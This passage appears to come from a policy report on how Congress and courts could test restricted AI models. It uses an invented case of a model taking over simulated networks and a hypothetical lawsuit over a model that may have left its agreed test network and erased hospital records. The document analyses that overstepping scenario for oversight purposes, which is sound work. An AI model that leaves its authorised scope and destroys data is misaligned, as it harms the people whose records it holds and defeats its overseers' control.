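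Suppose that Kestrel takes over 24 of the 40 networks at least once and the best public model takes over 21. Commerce was then right about Kestrel, but its second statement was false. It is harder to say whether Kestrel is better than the public model. If 20 networks fell to both models, Kestrel alone took over four and the public model alone took over one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The two sides could settle the question by pooling their 600 extra runs, which would give each model another 60 attempts at each of the five disputed networks.

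The committee publishes the number of networks, attempts and successes, and describes how hard the networks were to attack. The working attacks do not leave the room. Before publication, Commerce and the developer have five working days to identify passages that would help an attacker, but neither may object to a conclusion. The chair and ranking member decide any dispute together, and each may attach separate views.

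If they deadlock, the full House could decide. A House rule already sets out a similar process for the Intelligence Committee. If the president objects within five days of that committee's vote to disclose classified information, the committee can ask the full House to approve the disclosure. The Kestrel committee may not need such a vote, because it built its own tests and Commerce would struggle to classify the results. Its position would be weaker if it had copied the tests from the government's classified benchmark.

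The response to a breach depends on what went wrong. If a run reaches a real computer, the operator stops every run, preserves the log and tells the computer's owner within a day. Testing resumes once an outside technician has found the gap. If an investigator gives one of the attacks to an outsider, the developer or the Sergeant at Arms can suspend that person immediately. The side that chose the investigator then picks a replacement from the vetted list, and the other three keep working.

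The accounts close when the committee publishes its findings, about six weeks after the request. The House keeps the sealed log and the developer keeps a working copy of that version of Kestrel until the end of the next Congress, so a new majority that distrusts the findings can repeat the tests.

### How far Congress can protect and compel a test

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which Senator Gravel relied on in 1971, blocks both prosecutions and private lawsuits over members' legislative acts. In Gravel v. United States, the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause also covers an aide's work if it would cover the same work by a member. The committee's vote helps because a court is more likely to consider work legislative if it is part of an authorized inquiry than if it is an aide's private experiment.

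But the Court refused to extend the clause to Senator Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher. It also said that neither a senator nor an aide may break a valid criminal law while preparing for a legislative act, so an investigator who knowingly let Kestrel break into a real company's server could not rely on the clause. In 1979 the Court held that the clause does not protect newsletters and press releases from defamation suits. If the committee concludes that a developer lied about its model, members should say so at a hearing rather than on social media.

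Congress can compel companies to cooperate as long as it has a legislative purpose. In December 2026 Hashim and colleagues thought the board of the chipmaker Nvidia was likely to be subpoenaed in an inquiry into chips diverted to China. But House rules describe subpoenas for testimony and for records, papers and similar documents. The developer's test reports clearly fit that description, but it is much less certain that a committee could subpoena the use of a live model.

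Civil litigants have a clearer right to access than congressional committees do. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side can demand to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information and physical things, and Rule 45 extends this to people and organizations that aren't parties to the case. Congress could give its committees the same power by statute. Until then, committees will mostly depend on agreements with developers.

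Subpoenas are also slow to enforce against a company that resists. On October 1, 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage.com, a classified advertising site. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. A chamber can instead ask for prosecution for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and might be reluctant if the committee were investigating the administration.

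The minority usually cannot issue subpoenas. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the ranking members of two House committees had requested a closed-door briefing. Their questions covered vendor contracts, cybersecurity and document retention. As members of the minority, they could not compel answers. An access agreement that gave the majority and the minority their own runs would matter most to members like them.

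Giving both sides access also makes partisan misuse more likely. The majority could time a damaging result for the last weeks of a campaign, or an aide could use Kestrel to look for weaknesses in an opponent's website. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticize parties or politicians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That filter would hinder an investigation, because a committee may have to write that a cabinet secretary misled it. Limits on what Kestrel can target and a publication date agreed by both sides would work better.

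The committee should not rely on the threat of punishment. House staff who break the AI rules can in theory lose their access or their jobs, or even be jailed, but nobody reporters asked knew of any case of formal discipline. Most of the aides they interviewed did not know the rules.

### Why a judge cannot simply try the model

A judge has more power than a committee to order a test but much less freedom to run one personally. Under the American Bar Association's model code, which most states have adopted in some form, a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently." Federal judges follow a separate code that restricts private communications about a case. The Federal Rules of Evidence let them accept a fact without proof only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, and forbid them to testify at trials they preside over.

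These rules protect the adversarial process, in which each side can challenge the other's evidence. If a judge questioned a restricted model in chambers, the judge would in effect be a witness whom the lawyers could not cross-examine. They could not object to the wording of the questions or point out that the model answers differently when asked again.

Judges disagree about how far they may look beyond the evidence the parties present. In Rowe v. Gibson, a prisoner said that guards had given him his heartburn medicine at the wrong times. Judge Richard Posner consulted medical websites about the drug, and in 2015 his court revived the prisoner's lawsuit. A dissenting colleague objected that the court had gone outside the evidence. In 2024 another appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy could include installing an in-ground trampoline. He was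 interpreting the ordinary meaning of a word. A judge who asks a model to break into a simulated network is creating evidence about a disputed fact, which is harder to defend.

Careless use of AI can damage a court even when no fact-finding is involved. In July 2025, for example, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern in one chambers and a law clerk in the other had used AI on the drafts. The judiciary's interim guidance suggests that judges and staff consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

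Experts who test a model for one of the parties must show that they used reliable methods. In August 2025 the judiciary proposed a new evidence rule, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard when no expert presents it. An expert would still be preferable for a restricted model, because someone has to explain under cross-examination how many attempts the model made.

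### Illustration: a court decides what a model did

In this second invented case, a hospital hires a security firm to test its defenses, and the firm uses a restricted model. That night, patient records disappear. The hospital sues, alleging that the model left the agreed test network and erased them. The firm blames a hospital employee. Whatever erased the records also destroyed most of the logs, so the case depends on whether the model behaves as the hospital alleges.

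The hospital asks the judge to order a test and sends the request to the firm and to the developer, which is not a party to the lawsuit. If the government controls access to the model, it receives notice too. The judge's first order requires the developer to preserve the model version and settings the firm used that night. From then on, the judge and law clerks contact the developer or the tester only if both sides can see the exchange.

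The judge appoints an independent expert to run the tests and splits the bill between the hospital and the firm. Each side also names two experts of its own, whom the developer can challenge under the protective order. Both sides' experts get the same hours, the same information about the model and the same number of runs. Equal access costs the developer some money, and Rule 45 requires the judge to protect a nonparty like the developer from significant expense.

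The two sides first agree on a copy of the hospital's network and on the instructions the firm gave the model. The court's expert runs the model 200 times while both sides' experts watch. Each side then gets 100 private runs to explore its own theory. A side that wants to rely on any of its private runs must disclose all of them.

Suppose the model erases the records in 12 of the 200 shared runs, or 6 percent. Because the records did disappear, the judge has to compare that rate with the chance that an employee would erase them. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 on any given night, the model is about 60 times as likely as an employee to have erased them. The firm's lawyer might argue that there is only a 6 percent chance that the model was responsible, but 6 percent is how often the model erased the records in the shared runs.

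Finding no erasures in 200 runs would not rule out the model. A model that erased records in 1 percent of runs would have about a 13 percent chance of erasing none in 200, and a 1 percent rate would still make it ten times as likely as the employee to have erased the records. The court's expert would need about 3,000 runs without an erasure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At $50 each, those runs would cost $150,000, compared with $10,000 for 200. The judge should therefore choose the number of runs after hearing from both sides' statisticians, rather than accept the number the developer offers.

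The court's expert records the model's version, settings, instructions and every action it took, then testifies. Both sides can cross-examine the expert. If the judge wants to see the model run, the expert demonstrates it with the lawyers and a court reporter present. In the decision, the judge cites particular runs and explains why they were or weren't convincing.

This record is essential for an appeal because appeals courts don't normally take new evidence, and they accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. The appeals judges would read the sealed transcripts rather than run the model again. The public would get a version without any working attacks. When the case ends, the experts lose their access and return or destroy their copies, but the court keeps its own.

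A criminal case would need different terms. Federal rules generally let defendants keep test results to themselves unless they plan to use them at trial, so a judge could not require the defense to disclose every failed run. The prosecution might also have had access to the model for months through another agency. Equal access from indictment onward would not make up for that head start, so the judge might have to give the defense extra time.

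### Sending a support agency

Most committees would use a restricted model only occasionally, so it would be wasteful for each to build its own room and recruit its own testers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could do both for all of them, and it takes requests from ranking members as well as chairs.

Some proposals would move GAO in this direction. According to FedScoop, a June 2026 discussion draft of an AI bill would have GAO evaluate how well developers protect their models' weights. Forethought wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security agencies, and those agencies to keep logs of their AI use as federal records. The logs could show how an agency had used a model, which a committee could not learn by testing the model.

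GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to test a private company's products, so it would need an agreement with each developer or a new law. A full GAO report also often takes a year or so, and the Kestrel dispute would be over by then. A small standing team with its own vetted testers and accounts could work much faster, though its members would need protection from committee chairs who wanted a particular answer.

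Forethought also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. Toward the end it cost a little over $20 million a year, or more than $40 million in 2026 dollars. A permanent agency with broad technical expertise might cost roughly that much, which is far more than one testing team would need.

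### Running a model on the overseer's own machines

A committee can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission. In the Kestrel case, it could test the second half of Commerce's claim before the developer had answered its letter. If a model that anyone can download took over even a few of the simulated networks, the claim would be wrong. The committee could also use an open-weight model for ordinary work, such as sorting the agency's documents.

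Testing an open-weight model cannot establish what Kestrel does, so it would not help with the first half of the claim or in the hospital's lawsuit. If the open-weight model failed, the committee would learn little about the closed models on sale, since the best open-weight models are months behind them.

The machines are affordable. At an assumed $3 an hour each, eight rented AI chips would cost about $17,300 for 30 days of continuous use. Buying a comparable server could cost several hundred thousand dollars, but would keep the work off a cloud company's computers. Over a few years, hiring people who can run the server securely would probably cost more than the hardware.

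The model's origin could be a political problem. The strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026 was Chinese, and in January 2025 House administrators told staff not to use the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot for official work. A downloaded model on an isolated computer can't send the committee's files to China, but it might still give slanted answers or write code with hidden flaws, so a specialist should check anything important. These risks are small for a test on simulated networks, because the committee only needs to know whether the attack worked.

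### Government evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious alternative, the SAFE AI Act, would put testers in the developers' offices. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors released a draft of the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

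Hashim and colleagues explain that under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organizations.

Embedded evaluators would see far more than a visiting committee. The Kestrel investigators could test only a model they had heard of, while an evaluator inside the company could examine one that the developer had told nobody about. Evaluators would also know the company's tools, so the company would find it harder to mislead them about what a search or test requires. But people who work among a company's engineers every day may come to share their views or hope for a job at the company.

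Congress would have a bigger problem because the evaluators would belong to the executive branch. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report about the Commerce Department's testing center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A judge would also find it hard to treat the center's findings as independent if the government were a party to the case.

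Congress could amend the draft to require the evaluators to send their reports to the chair and ranking member of the relevant committees at the same time as to the Commerce Secretary. The amendment could also let either member request a particular test, and protect evaluators who testify that their superiors changed a finding. A committee would then have good evidence about most models, and would need its own access only when it had reason to distrust the evaluators or their department.

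Even if the bill passes, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, those measures would take effect around January 1, 2029, two days before the Congress that passed it ends.
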